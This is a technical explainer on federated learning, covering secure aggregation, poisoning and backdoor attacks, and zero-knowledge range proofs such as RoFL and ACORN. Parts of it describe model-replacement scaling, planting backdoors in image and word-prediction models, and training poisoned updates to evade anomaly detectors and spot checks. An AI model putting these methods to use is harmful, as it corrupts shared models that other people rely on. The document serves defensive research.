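# Secure aggregation and poisoning robustness in federated learning

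## Why a server that sees only sums cannot spot a poisoned update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client sends a proposed change to the model, called an update, to a central server that coordinates the training. The usual example is the phone keyboard that predicts the next word. People's messages are the best training data for it, but most people would rather not upload them.

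Updates reveal a good deal about the data behind them, so cryptographers designed secure aggregation, a type of protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the clients' updates. This protects clients' data from the server, but it doesn't protect the model from poisoning, in which clients send updates meant to ruin the model or plant behaviour they have chosen. It also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, which is the most obvious way to catch poisoning.

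### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server holds the model as a long list of parameters, w, and sends it to n clients. Client i trains the model on its own data, arrives at slightly different parameters, and returns the difference as its update Δᵢ. The server then averages:

w′ = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

The new model w′ goes out to the next group of clients. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) puts the smallest workable group at between 100 and 10,000 clients, depending on the application, and the length of an update at hundreds of thousands or millions of entries. A client may compute its update in one step over all its data, and the update is then a gradient, the direction of change that reduces the model's error fastest. More often, the client takes many small steps and sends the accumulated result.

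### What a single update gives away

An update is computed from training data, and someone who sees the update can sometimes recover that data. In some networks, each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant (the bias), and passes the result on only if it is positive. If a single training example x activates a neuron, the gradient for that neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is c, where c is a number that depends on the rest of the network. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. For example, if the weight gradient is (0.18, 0.02) and the bias gradient is 0.2, the input was (0.9, 0.1).

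When several examples activate the same neuron, the division returns a mixture of them, so earlier versions of the attack recovered only a fraction of any large batch. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) describe a way around this limit. Once the server has recovered one example, it can calculate that example's contribution to every other neuron, subtract it, and look for neurons with only one example left. A server that only observed an honest round recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the ImageNet photographs in batches of up to 128.

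That result applies to a two-layer network with freshly randomised weights and a client that takes a single gradient step. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested the attacks then available under more ordinary conditions and thought the threat was overrated. They found that many local steps made reconstruction much harder, that the attacks worked only early in training, and that even coarse rounding of the update was a good defence. Their claim that a passive server could recover no more than one image by solving equations of this kind is now out of date. Their point about local steps still applies to the newer attack, which needs the one-step gradient.

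Some leaks can be exploited without a sophisticated attack. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained a next-word predictor in which 94 per cent of the parameters were word embeddings, blocks of numbers that each belong to one dictionary word. A client's training changed only the blocks for words that occurred in its data. Anyone who can read such an update can therefore list the words in the client's data, however many local steps the client took.

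### Masks that cancel

The same worry about typed words motivated *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the protocol that most later work builds on. To hide the updates, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up all the updates. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock.

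Suppose three clients, A, B and C, each hold one number and work modulo 1000. A and B are honest and hold 2 and 3. C is an attacker and sends 100. A and B share the mask 417, A and C share 852, and B and C share 639.

| Client | Value | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 417 + 852 | 271 |
| B | 3 | − 417 + 639 | 225 |
| C | 100 | − 852 − 639 | 609 |

The three messages add up to 1105, which is 105 modulo 1000, the correct total. The server cannot tell that 609 came from an attacker, because three honest clients with 35 each would have sent the same messages if their masks had been 500, 736 and 690. Any three values that add up to 105 could have produced these messages, and the number of masks that fit is the same for each such set of values, so the messages reveal nothing beyond the total. In a real update every entry has its own mask, so the same argument applies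 to each entry.

Exchanging million-entry masks between every pair of clients would take too much bandwidth. Instead, each pair agrees on a short seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which two parties exchange public keys and derive the same secret. Each client then expands the seed into the full mask on its own device.

Phones can lose their connection, and if a client drops out after agreeing on masks, those masks remain in the other clients' numbers. If B drops out, the server adds 271 and 609 and gets 880 instead of 102. To correct the total, it needs B's masks, 417 and 639. So every client first uses secret sharing to split its secret key into pieces, which it distributes among the other clients. Too few pieces reveal nothing about the key. In Adi Shamir's version, the secret is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and the pieces are other points on the curve. For the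 secret 5 and the line 5 + 3x, the pieces at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14. Any two pieces determine the line, but one alone is compatible with every secret. If enough of the remaining clients send their pieces of B's key, the server can rebuild B's masks.

Now suppose that B was only slow, and its 225 arrives when the server already has both masks. The server can then compute 225 + 417 − 639 = 3, which is B's private value. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by having each client add an additional mask, made from a private seed that the client also splits among the others. For any given client, the survivors release pieces of the key if the client dropped out or pieces of the private seed if its update arrived, but never both.

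Whether that is enough depends on how badly the server may behave. A semi-honest server follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages it receives. A malicious server may do anything. For example, it could tell half the clients that B dropped out and the other half that B did not, and so collect both kinds of piece. To prevent this, the protocol adds a round in which the clients sign the list of survivors. It also relies on a registry of client keys so that the server cannot invent clients. If more than two thirds of all clients must cooperate to recover any secret from its pieces, even a server colluding with just under a third of the clients learns only a sum over the rest.

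Secure aggregation adds a modest amount to what clients send: with about a thousand clients and a million 16-bit entries, each client transmits 1.73 times what it would send in the clear. Dropouts slow the server. In one test with 500 clients, its computing time rose from 2 seconds to 62 when a tenth of them dropped out. Each client's work also grows with the size of the group, because every client shares a mask with every other. In *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) had each client share masks with only a few neighbours, whose number grows as the logarithm of the group size. Against a semi-honest server, each client's overhead in a group of a billion is then the same as it was before in a group of a thousand. Newer designs change who does the work (in *DisAgg*, a small committee of clients adds the updates), but the server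 still ends up with a total.

### How one client replaces the model

A total is easy to move. Suppose the attacker wants the next model to be X. Put X in place of w′ in the averaging formula and solve for the attacker's own update:

Δ(attacker) = n(X − w) − (sum of the other clients' updates) ≈ n(X − w)

Late in training, honest updates pull in different directions and largely cancel. The attacker can therefore train a bad model, subtract the current model from it, and multiply the difference by the number of clients. Suppose there are ten clients and the attacker wants to move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.70. It sends 2.0, which is ten times the difference. If the other nine updates add up to 0.05, the server divides the total of 2.05 by ten, and the parameter becomes 0.705.

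Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement. Their server multiplies the sum of the updates by a learning rate η and divides it by the number of enrolled participants, n, so the attacker multiplies its update by n/η to cancel that scaling. The multiplier was 100 in both of their experiments, and one attacker planted the behaviour in one round. An attacker who does not know the right multiplier can increase it each round and observe the effect on the model.

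Untargeted poisoning degrades the model's overall performance or prevents it from learning at all. A backdoor preserves overall accuracy but changes the model's behaviour on inputs the attacker chooses. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds and a word predictor finish a particular sentence with a particular brand name. Green cars appear in ordinary photographs, so the image backdoor works without further action by the attacker.

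Attacks also differ in method. A client can poison its data, for instance by relabelling pictures of a 7 as a 1, and then follow the normal training procedure, or it can craft the update directly, as in model replacement. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that modern attackers optimise their crafted updates to pass common defences. Crafting is much more effective. In the word-prediction task, 8 compromised clients out of 80,000 achieved with crafted updates what took 400 with poisoned data. But data poisoning has the advantage that the client follows the training procedure exactly, so even a perfect proof that it did so would not expose the attack.

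### The conflict

A server that could see each update could discard those with much larger norms than the rest, take the median of each parameter instead of the average, or use Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that a single client can push the average anywhere. For example, the numbers 2, 3 and 100 have a median of 3 but an average of 35.

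Secure aggregation puts these remedies out of reach, and the argument is short:

1. Outlier filters, medians and distance-based rules take the individual updates as their input.
2. Under secure aggregation the server has the sum of the updates and learns nothing else about them.
3. Sets of updates with the same sum can differ in exactly the respects that matter to those rules.
4. So the server cannot run the rules as their designers wrote them.

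The three-client example establishes line 3. The values 2, 3 and 100 have a median of 3 and a clear outlier, while 35, 35 and 35 have a median of 35 and no outlier. Both sets add up to 105, so a server that sees only the sum cannot tell them apart. As for line 1, *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that designers of Krum, trimmed means and medians typically assumed raw or lightly processed updates. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) likewise list inspecting local updates as something a server can do only where secure aggregation is absent.

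Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubted that the server loses much by this. Honest clients vary so widely that it has to tolerate odd updates anyway, and an attacker who knows the detector can train against it by minimising

α · L(class) + (1 − α) · L(anomaly)

where the first term measures errors on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, and the second measures how unusual the model looks to the detector. Models trained in this way did get past fairly sophisticated detectors. But evasion costs the attacker something. A client that has to keep its update within a length B can shift the average by at most B/n, and multiplying by n is no longer open to it. A crude filter that caught only enormous updates would therefore already be worth having, and secure aggregation removes even that one.

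### What the server can still do with the total

The server can examine the sum and the resulting model. Bonawitz and colleagues expected to notice obviously malformed sums and repeat the round with other clients. If honest values never exceed 10, a total of 105 from three clients is impossible, so somebody has cheated. Their example of a cheat that is hard to detect is a client that doubles its real values. If C sends 8 instead of its real value, 4, the total is 13, which looks ordinary.

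The server can also test the new model on its own data. This works against untargeted poisoning, which Lycklama and colleagues expect a server to notice eventually because accuracy stops improving. It works badly against a backdoor, because accuracy stays normal and the tester does not know to include the inputs that trigger it, such as pictures of green cars. The server can still try to repair the finished model, for example by pruning neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted pruning among the defences that federated learning rules out. That seems right for the clients' own models but too strong for the joint model, which the server holds unencrypted.

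The server cannot identify the malicious client, or remove its contribution and keep the rest, because it does not know whose update to subtract from 105, or how large that update is. Shrinking the total does not help, because a fifth of 105 is 21 and C still accounts for 20 of it. The server can discard the whole round, but *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) warns that a single malicious client could then block training altogether by spoiling one round after another. Separate sums over small, overlapping groups of clients would narrow the search, as in FedGT, a group-testing method mentioned in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026). However, smaller groups hide each member's update less well.

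### Private does not mean correct

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that their protocol keeps honest clients' updates private, but they acknowledge that they do not prove the sum correct. A client can distribute inconsistent shares of its key or send malformed messages that cause others to abort, and they leave identifying the client responsible to future work.

A client can also misuse the masks. Suppose C subtracts 139 instead of 639. The server receives 109 from C and the total comes to 605. C would have sent the same message if it had entered 600 with the correct masks, so nobody can tell which it did. Proving that C's value is small doesn't protect the total if C can add another 500 through the mask. In the ACORN protocols, Bell and colleagues therefore have each client prove that its own input is within bounds, and have the clients jointly check that their masking keys match.

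### Ways round the conflict

A server can check an update without reading it if the client attaches a proof that the hidden update has some property, usually that it is not too long. The client first makes a commitment, which fixes a secret number without revealing it. For example, a client that publishes a scrambled combination of the number 3 and a long random string cannot later claim that the number was 4. A zero-knowledge proof then establishes a statement about the hidden data and reveals nothing else, so the client can prove that the committed number lies between 0 and 10 without revealing which it is. The proof must also have soundness, meaning that a client whose number is 100 will fail except with very small probability. A validity check is a public test that every update must pass before it enters the sum. Because it tests each update separately, it uses a limit set in advance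 and cannot make the comparisons between clients that a median or Krum depends on.

One can keep the comparison by running the rule on data that nobody can read. The clients use secret sharing to split their updates among several parties, who then carry out a secure multiparty computation, a joint calculation that reveals only the agreed output and keeps the inputs hidden. For example, three colleagues could learn their average salary without telling each other what they earn. Secure aggregation is a simple case that needs little computation because it only adds. Medians and distances require comparisons and multiplications, and Lycklama and colleagues judged that the general-purpose techniques for these operations have too much overhead to be practical in federated learning.

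Secure hardware makes individual updates readable inside a sealed part of a processor, which the machine's owner should not be able to inspect. Ordinary filters can then check the updates there.

Differential privacy limits each client's influence without trying to detect poisoned updates. Clients clip their updates to a fixed maximum length, and random noise is added to the total, so no single client can change the result by much. This limit depends on every client clipping its update, which an attacker may not do, so someone has to check.

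## How RoFL proves that a hidden update is small

RoFL is a secure aggregation system in which every client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is small. Lycklama and colleagues at ETH Zurich posted it in 2021 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. RoFL uses a single server and generates its masks with the 2020 protocol in which each client shares masks with only a few neighbours.

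The server sets a norm bound, B, and honest clients clip their updates to stay within it. B can limit either the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate in the update, or the L2 norm, which is the update's Euclidean length. The update (3, −4), for example, has an L∞ norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 5. The server can choose B by computing an update on public data or by taking a small multiple of the median norm that clients report.

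### Commitments that add up

A client first rounds each coordinate of its update to an 8-bit or 16-bit integer. It then commits to each integer separately, using a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying them. For an element g of the group, computing g^x from x is quick. Recovering x from g^x is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer when x can be any number up to q, the size of the group. Here q is a number with about 76 digits.

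For a coordinate w with mask r, the client sends an ElGamal commitment, a pair of group elements:

(g^w · h^r, g^r)

Both g and h are public, but nobody knows which power of g equals h. The value part, g^w · h^r, encodes the coordinate w and hides it with the mask r. The mask part, g^r, encodes only the mask.

Multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so when the server multiplies the value parts from all clients, it gets g raised to the sum of the coordinates, times h raised to the sum of the masks. The usual unmasking procedure gives the server the sum of the masks, so it can divide out the power of h, leaving g raised to the sum of the coordinates. That sum is small enough for the server to find by searching, which took 0.39 seconds for 262,000 coordinates.

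The powers of 2 modulo 23 form a toy group with 11 elements, so exponents are taken modulo 11. Let g = 2 and h = 3, and let A, B and C hold 2, 3 and 4.

| Client | Value w | Mask r | Value part | Mask part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The value parts multiply to 144, which is 6 modulo 23. Since 6 is 2⁹ modulo 23, the total is 9. The mask parts multiply to 576, which is 2⁰ = 1 modulo 23, so the masks cancel.

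Under plain secure aggregation, C could secretly add 500 to the total by using a false mask. In RoFL, the mask is an exponent of h, so it cannot pass for part of the value. A false mask can be detected because it changes the product of the mask parts. If C uses the mask 3 instead of 2, the product is 2 instead of 1.

RoFL checks the sum of the clients' masks, which is enough because false masks that cancel each other do no harm. Lycklama and colleagues considered making each client prove that it had generated its masks honestly, but the proof would have had to cover key agreements and the expansion of every seed, which would have taken far too much computation. Each client must still prove that it used the same mask in both parts of each commitment. Otherwise, it could pass the mask check and still leave the total unreadable.

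### Proving that a number is in range

A range proof shows that a committed number lies between two limits. RoFL uses the range proofs from *Bulletproofs*, which Bünz, Bootle and colleagues designed for payments with hidden amounts, where a negative amount would create money from nothing.

The proof works on binary digits. For example, to show that its number, 5, lies between 0 and 7, a client commits to the digits a = (1, 0, 1), whose place values are 1, 2 and 4, and to b = (0, −1, 0), which is a with 1 subtracted from every entry. It then proves that the digits, weighted by their place values, add up to the committed number, that b is a minus 1, and that each entry of a multiplied by the matching entry of b gives 0. Each product is 0 only if the entry of a is 0 or 1, and three binary digits cannot represent more than 7. A client with the number 100 would need an entry that is not a binary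 digit, such as the first entry of a = (100, 0, 0), and the proof would fail because 100 × 99 is not 0.

Proving each of these equations separately would take too much space, so the client proves a random combination of them. The verifier picks a random number y, and the client shows that the products, multiplied by 1, y, y² and so on, add up to 0. If even one product is not 0, this sum is a nonzero polynomial in y, which equals 0 for at most as many values of y as there are digits. Since y has q possible values, a client that cheats will almost certainly fail the check. Another random number merges all the conditions into one claim about the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The client has blinded these vectors with random numbers.

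The client could now send both blinded vectors, but they are as long as the list of digits. Instead it folds them. It splits each vector into a left and a right half and commits to the cross terms, which are the inner products of the left half of one vector with the right half of the other. The verifier picks a random x, and the client combines the halves:

a′ = x · a(left) + x⁻¹ · a(right)

b′ = x⁻¹ · b(left) + x · b(right)

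The inner product of a′ and b′ equals the original inner product plus the two cross terms, one multiplied by x² and the other by x⁻². The client fixed the cross terms before it knew x, so it cannot adjust them to make a false claim pass the check. The client repeats the folding until each vector has a single entry.

An update with 262,144 coordinates of 8 bits each has 2²¹ digits, so 21 folds are enough. Each fold adds two group elements to the proof. The proof for the whole update contains 46 group elements and five numbers, or about 1.6 kilobytes.

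The client can derive the verifier's random numbers by hashing its own messages so far, so it doesn't have to wait for the verifier to send them. Bünz and colleagues warn that the hash must also cover the statement being proved, or an attacker can prove false statements. Negative coordinates also have to be shifted into a nonnegative range. Multiplying a commitment by g¹²⁸ adds 128 to the hidden number, so a range of −128 to 127 becomes 0 to 255.

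Lycklama and colleagues also tried Groth16, whose proofs take up only 192 bytes. For 8,192 coordinates, the client needed 610 seconds with Groth16 and 5.5 seconds with Bulletproofs. Groth16 also requires a trusted setup, in which whoever generates the public parameters could forge proofs by keeping the secret used to create them.

### Euclidean length and the wraparound problem

A limit on each coordinate is a weak limit on the whole update. If each of 262,144 coordinates can be as large as 1, the update's length, or L2 norm, can reach 512. An L2 bound limits the length directly and still lets honest clients make a few coordinates large.

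To prove an L2 bound, the client sends a further commitment, c′, to the square of each coordinate. If c is the value part of the original commitment, raising it to the power w gives

c^w = g^(w²) · h^(wr)

So the client can show that c′ contains the right square by proving that it raised c to the number inside c and then changed only the power of h. The server multiplies all the c′ together to get a commitment to the sum of the squares, and the client proves that this sum is below B².

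That isn't sufficient, because exponents wrap around at q. Suppose q is 101. The update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which counts as 0, so an update longer than 10 would pass as having length 0. A single coordinate can also wrap around. For example, 45² is 2025, which is 5 modulo 101.

RoFL therefore also requires a range proof for each coordinate. If B is 3, this excludes no honest client, because the square of any coordinate above 3 would alone exceed B². The squares of two coordinates within this limit add up to at most 18, which is less than 101. In a real system, the squares of 262,144 coordinates of 16 bits each add up to at most 2⁵⁰, while q is about 2²⁵². *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) still needs a limit on each coordinate for this reason, although its limit can be much looser.

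### Checking a random sample

Most of the client's computing time goes into range proofs. For an L∞ bound, RoFL can save much of this time by having the client prove only a random sample of coordinates. The server chooses the sample after the client has uploaded its commitments, so the client can't change its values once it knows which ones will be checked. The client is exposed if even one sampled coordinate is out of range.

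If m of ℓ coordinates are too large and the server checks k of them, the probability that it misses all m is

C(ℓ − m, k) / C(ℓ, k) ≈ (1 − m/ℓ)^k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When 0.5 per cent of the coordinates are too large, about 3,700 checks bring this probability down to 10⁻⁸. In an update with 262,000 coordinates, that is a sample of 1.4 per cent. But if only one coordinate is too large, the same sample finds it just 1.4 per cent of the time. It finds at least one of ten about 13 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 76 per cent of the time.

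RoFL's protection therefore depends on how few out-of-bound coordinates an attacker needs. Lycklama and colleagues defend the figure of 0.5 per cent with experiments. In an ordinary model-replacement attack on a digit-recognition model, 82 per cent of the malicious update's coordinates broke the bound. They then tested an attacker who scales up only the largest coordinates and clips the rest. A backdoor that labels green cars as birds always worked with 10 per cent of the coordinates scaled up, worked less than half the time with 5 per cent, and never worked with 2 per cent or less. In the digit task the attacker needed fewer, but still more than 2 per cent. They concede that an attack through a single coordinate is conceivable, but expect it would have to be extremely sophisticated.

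Bell and colleagues, who designed ACORN, think that sampling is not enough, because changing one or a few coordinates by a large amount can corrupt a model. They were criticising *zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022), which checks a much smaller share of the coordinates than RoFL does. Its clients must prove that each sampled coordinate is both in range and correctly masked, and the masking proof takes a lot of computation. *zPROBE* assumes that attackers alter many coordinates to have more effect. In a model with 60,000 parameters, 15 checks have a 99.5 per cent chance of catching a client that altered 30 per cent of them. A client that altered only one parameter would escape detection 3,999 times out of 4,000.

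The objection applies to RoFL's spot checks too, at least for sabotage. Adding a huge number to the output for "bird" makes an image classifier answer "bird" every time. The server has some protection because it sees the total, and no coordinate of the total can exceed n · B if all n clients stay within the bound. But an attacker whose oversized coordinate is not sampled can still contribute most of that n · B alone. It is unclear whether this is enough for a backdoor, because the RoFL experiments trimmed an ordinary malicious update and did not train one to work through a few coordinates.

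Spot checks cannot replace the full set of range proofs for an L2 bound. With q = 101 and B = 3 again, an attacker might want to send ten coordinates of 2, whose squares add up to 40, above the limit of 9. If the attacker adds one coordinate of 8, the sum becomes 104, which is 3 modulo 101 and passes. Only the 8 is out of range, and a sample from hundreds of thousands of coordinates would probably miss it. With a real q, the extra coordinate would have to be so large that the server could not decode that part of the total. Two colluding clients could avoid this problem by sending opposite values in that coordinate, which cancel in the total.

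RoFL instead reduces the work needed for L2 proofs by having clients train fewer numbers. A fixed random matrix expands these into a full update of the same Euclidean length, so a bound on the length of the smaller vector also applies to the full update. In an image classifier, this reduced the number of coordinates from 273,000 to 40,000, and accuracy fell from 85 to 82 per cent.

### When a check fails

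If a client's proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client as corrupt. If the masks do not cancel, the server cannot identify whose mask was false. It abandons the round and tries again with other clients, so an attacker can still waste rounds.

Ma and colleagues count RoFL among the systems that must abort once the server detects cheating, and Bell and colleagues also list it as unable to handle invalid updates. These assessments are harsher than the RoFL paper's description of the system. A server that checks the proofs before unmasking could presumably treat a rejected client as a dropout, but that does not help with false masks.

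Checking proofs is slow, so the server can also postpone it. It adds up the updates, sends out the new model, and checks the old proofs while clients train. If a proof fails, the server aborts the new round and restores the earlier model. But by then, clients may have trained on a model that an attacker designed to extract their data. To protect them, the server waits for the old proofs to pass before it unmasks the new total. Checking proofs in parallel with training gave a speed-up of 39 per cent for the large image classifier and 18 per cent for a text model.

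RoFL guarantees a correct total only if the server is semi-honest, since the server runs the checks. Lycklama and colleagues claim that even a malicious server that colludes with some of the clients learns only the total and that each update is within bounds. Their privacy claim relies on the privacy guarantee of the underlying secure aggregation protocol and on a trustworthy registry of client keys.

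Ma and colleagues point out that nobody has formally proved this claim for the protocol with range proofs added. The standard argument uses a simulator, a hypothetical program that must imitate the honest clients' messages without knowing their updates. It sends random-looking messages first and adjusts the masks later, once it is clear which clients have dropped out. RoFL's commitments fix the masks from the start, so the simulator cannot adjust them. This leaves a gap in the proof but does not provide an attack, and Ma and colleagues do not rule out a protocol that is secure against malicious servers.

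Privacy and soundness also depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it. Such a computer could recover r from a stored mask part and then work out w. But it could also break the Diffie–Hellman exchange that produces the masks in ordinary secure aggregation, so the commitments add little to that risk.

### What the proofs cost

Later systems have much shorter proofs, so RoFL's measurements are now mainly of historical interest. For an update with 262,000 coordinates, a client with 16 virtual processors needed 154 seconds to prove an L∞ bound and 157 seconds to prove an L2 bound. A client with two virtual processors needed about eight minutes for either. Spot checks reduced the 16-processor client's time for the L∞ proof from 154 seconds to 9, and the server's work per client from 19 seconds to 3.

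Lycklama and colleagues also ran complete training rounds with 48 clients. The table gives the seconds per round and, in brackets, the computing time as a multiple of plain secure aggregation's. For the two larger models, they extrapolated the times for proving every coordinate of the full update.

| Task | Coordinates | Plain secure aggregation | L2 | L2, shortened update | L∞ | L∞, spot checks |
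|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 | 131 (63×) | 26 (13×) | 122 (58×) | 20 (9×) |
| Images, small model | 62,000 | 2 | 280 (153×) | 53 (29×) | 251 (137×) | 38 (21×) |
| Images, large model | 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 (106×) | 208 (10×) | 2,216 (104×) | 131 (6×) |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,623 (6×) | not tested | 5,386 (6×) | 1,114 (1.3×) |

The multiples for the Shakespeare model are low because its training was already slow, taking almost 15 minutes per round. Proving every coordinate would still have added more than an hour.

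With 262,000 coordinates, each client uploaded 51 megabytes for an L∞ bound and 75 for an L2 bound, compared with about one megabyte for an unprotected update. The range proof accounts for almost none of this. Each coordinate needs 64 bytes for its commitment and 128 for the proof that both parts of the commitment contain the same mask, whereas an unprotected coordinate takes 4. An L2 bound adds about 96 more bytes per coordinate for the square and its proof. Spot checks barely change the upload size, because the client must commit to every coordinate before it learns which ones the server will check.

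## How ACORN and RiseFL shorten the proof

RoFL's uploads are large because the client commits to every coordinate separately. Each commitment takes at least 32 bytes, the size of one group element, so the commitments for a million coordinates take at least 32 megabytes.

Bell and colleagues developed the ACORN protocols, mostly at Google. In these protocols, the client makes one commitment to the whole update. In the simpler of the two, ACORN-detect, the server abandons the round when it detects cheating, while ACORN-robust can continue without the cheating client. RiseFL, a later system, keeps a commitment for every coordinate but needs much less computing time.

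### One commitment for the whole update

A Pedersen vector commitment uses a different public group element for each coordinate:

C = g₁^x₁ · g₂^x₂ · … · gₗ^xₗ · h^r

Here x₁ to xₗ are the coordinates of the update and r is a random number. C is a single 256-bit group element, however long the update is.

In the toy group of powers of 2 modulo 23, let g₁ = 2, g₂ = 3 and h = 13. The update (3, 2) with r = 1 gives 8 · 9 · 13, which is 16 modulo 23. The update (5, 1) with r = 5 also gives 16. Every update fits the commitment for some r, so C alone reveals nothing about the update, even to someone with unlimited computing power. A client could cheat by finding a second update and a matching r, but in a group of realistic size it would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to do so.

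The masked update also has to shrink, because the masks are now numbers modulo q, which has 76 digits, and masking each 16-bit coordinate separately would turn 2 bytes into 32. The client packs several coordinates into one number before masking it. In decimal, it could pack 12, 7 and 30 as 030,007,012. If another client sends 001,020,005, the sum is 031,027,017, and the server reads off the totals 17, 27 and 31. With 500 clients and 16-bit coordinates, ten coordinates fit into each number.

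Packing fails if any total overflows into the next slot. A client with an oversized coordinate would also corrupt the next slot's total, so ACORN-detect needs range proofs even to decode the sum.

Bell and colleagues compared upload sizes for 1,000 clients and 2¹⁸ (262,144) coordinates:

| Method | Upload per client |
|---|---|
| Update in the clear | 705 KB |
| Plain secure aggregation | 1,030 KB |
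| ACORN-detect | 1,032 KB |
| RoFL | over 51,000 KB |

In this comparison, most of the increase over the clear update comes from widening each coordinate from 22 bits to 32 so that it can hold a total over 1,000 clients. The validity check adds only 2 KB.

### A rough bound from random projections

With all the coordinates inside one commitment, the client can't attach a range proof to each of them as in RoFL. ACORN-detect starts instead from a cheap but imprecise test that Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Vadim Lyubashevsky published in 2022. It shows that no coordinate of a hidden vector is larger than some limit B′:

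1. The client commits to the vector and to 128 random masks.
2. The server draws 128 random rows. Each row has one entry per coordinate, which is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each.
3. For each row, the client multiplies the coordinates by the entries, adds up the products, adds a mask and sends the result. Such a sum is called a random projection.
4. The server checks that every result lies between −B′/2 and B′/2, and the client proves that the results match its commitments.

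Suppose a cheating client has a coordinate a that is larger than B′. Let s be the result for one row without that coordinate. The full result is s, s + a or s − a, depending on the row's entry for a. The permitted range is only B′ wide, so if s is inside it, s + a and s − a are both outside. The entry is 0 half the time, so the client fails each row with probability at least 1/2, whether or not s is in the range. It therefore passes all 128 rows with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The client can't choose a mask that improves these odds, because it commits to the mask before it sees the rows.

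The range must be wide for an honest client, because its results are sums over many coordinates and the masks must be large enough to hide those sums. The client must start again with fresh masks whenever a result falls outside the range, so that the results it sends have the same distribution whatever the update was. Ma and colleagues put the average at about 2.7 attempts. Bell and colleagues set B′ to more than 2,500 times the honest limit, multiplied by the square root of the number of coordinates. For a vector with a million entries, B′ is about 2.5 million times the honest limit, which makes the bound useless as a defence against poisoning.

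### From rough to exact

The rough bound rules out wraparound, which RoFL prevents by adding range proofs to its L2 check. An exact bound then follows from some number theory.

To prove that x lies between 0 and 7, the client shows that 4x(7 − x) + 1 is the sum of three squares. If x is in range, this number is positive and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and every such number is the sum of three squares. If x is out of range, the number is negative and cannot be a sum of squares. For example, x = 5 gives 41, which is 6² + 2² + 1², while x = 9 gives −71.

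But if the arithmetic wraps around at 101, −71 counts as 30, which is 5² + 2² + 1², and the cheat passes. The rough test prevents this by showing that all the numbers in the equation are too small for their squares to reach q. With 262,144 coordinates of 16 bits, it keeps every number below about 170 billion. The square of 170 billion has 23 digits, far fewer than q's 76, so an equation that holds modulo q must also hold for ordinary whole numbers.

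The client now has one equation for each coordinate, plus the claim that its projections are correct. As in Bulletproofs, it adds these together with random weights, which leaves a single claim about the inner product of two long vectors. Folding then shrinks the proof to about 50 group elements. The vectors have about eight entries per coordinate, regardless of how many bits the coordinate has, whereas in RoFL they have one entry per bit.

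To prove an L2 bound of B, the client shows that B² minus the squared L2 norm of its update is a sum of four squares, as every non-negative integer is. The rough test again rules out wraparound.

### Proving that the masks cancel

To guard against false masks, each client in ACORN-detect makes a second vector commitment, to its combined mask, and proves that the message it sent is the sum of that mask and the packed, committed update. The protocol must also check that the clients' masks add up to S, the total mask that the server subtracts at the end.

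The clients prove this jointly. Multiplying their mask commitments gives the server a commitment to the sum of the masks. The server divides out S. If the masks really add up to S, only h^R is left, where R is the sum of the clients' random numbers rᵢ. The clients then show that they know R between them:

1. Client i picks a random kᵢ and sends h^kᵢ.
2. The server reveals a random number e, which it committed to earlier.
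3. Client i returns tᵢ = e · rᵢ + kᵢ.
4. The server checks that h raised to the sum of the tᵢ equals (h^R)^e times the product of the h^kᵢ.

Suppose two clients have rᵢ values of 3 and 4 and kᵢ values of 5 and 2, and e is 2. Their answers are 11 and 10, which add up to 21, or 2 · 7 + 7. If the masks did not add up to S, powers of g₁, g₂ and so on would remain alongside h^R, and the clients could not produce matching answers without solving a discrete logarithm.

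Clients can't compute e by hashing, as they would in an ordinary proof, because no client sees all the others' messages. The server has to choose e instead, and the early commitment stops a malicious server from adapting it to what the clients send. As in RoFL, a failed check does not show which client's mask was false.

### What ACORN-detect costs

Bell and colleagues ran the client on one laptop core, where it took 76 seconds for 2¹⁸ 16-bit coordinates and 296 seconds for 2²⁰. A Pixel 6 Pro phone took about three times as long. The server can check many proofs together, and it verified those of 500 clients in 131 seconds for 2¹⁸ coordinates.

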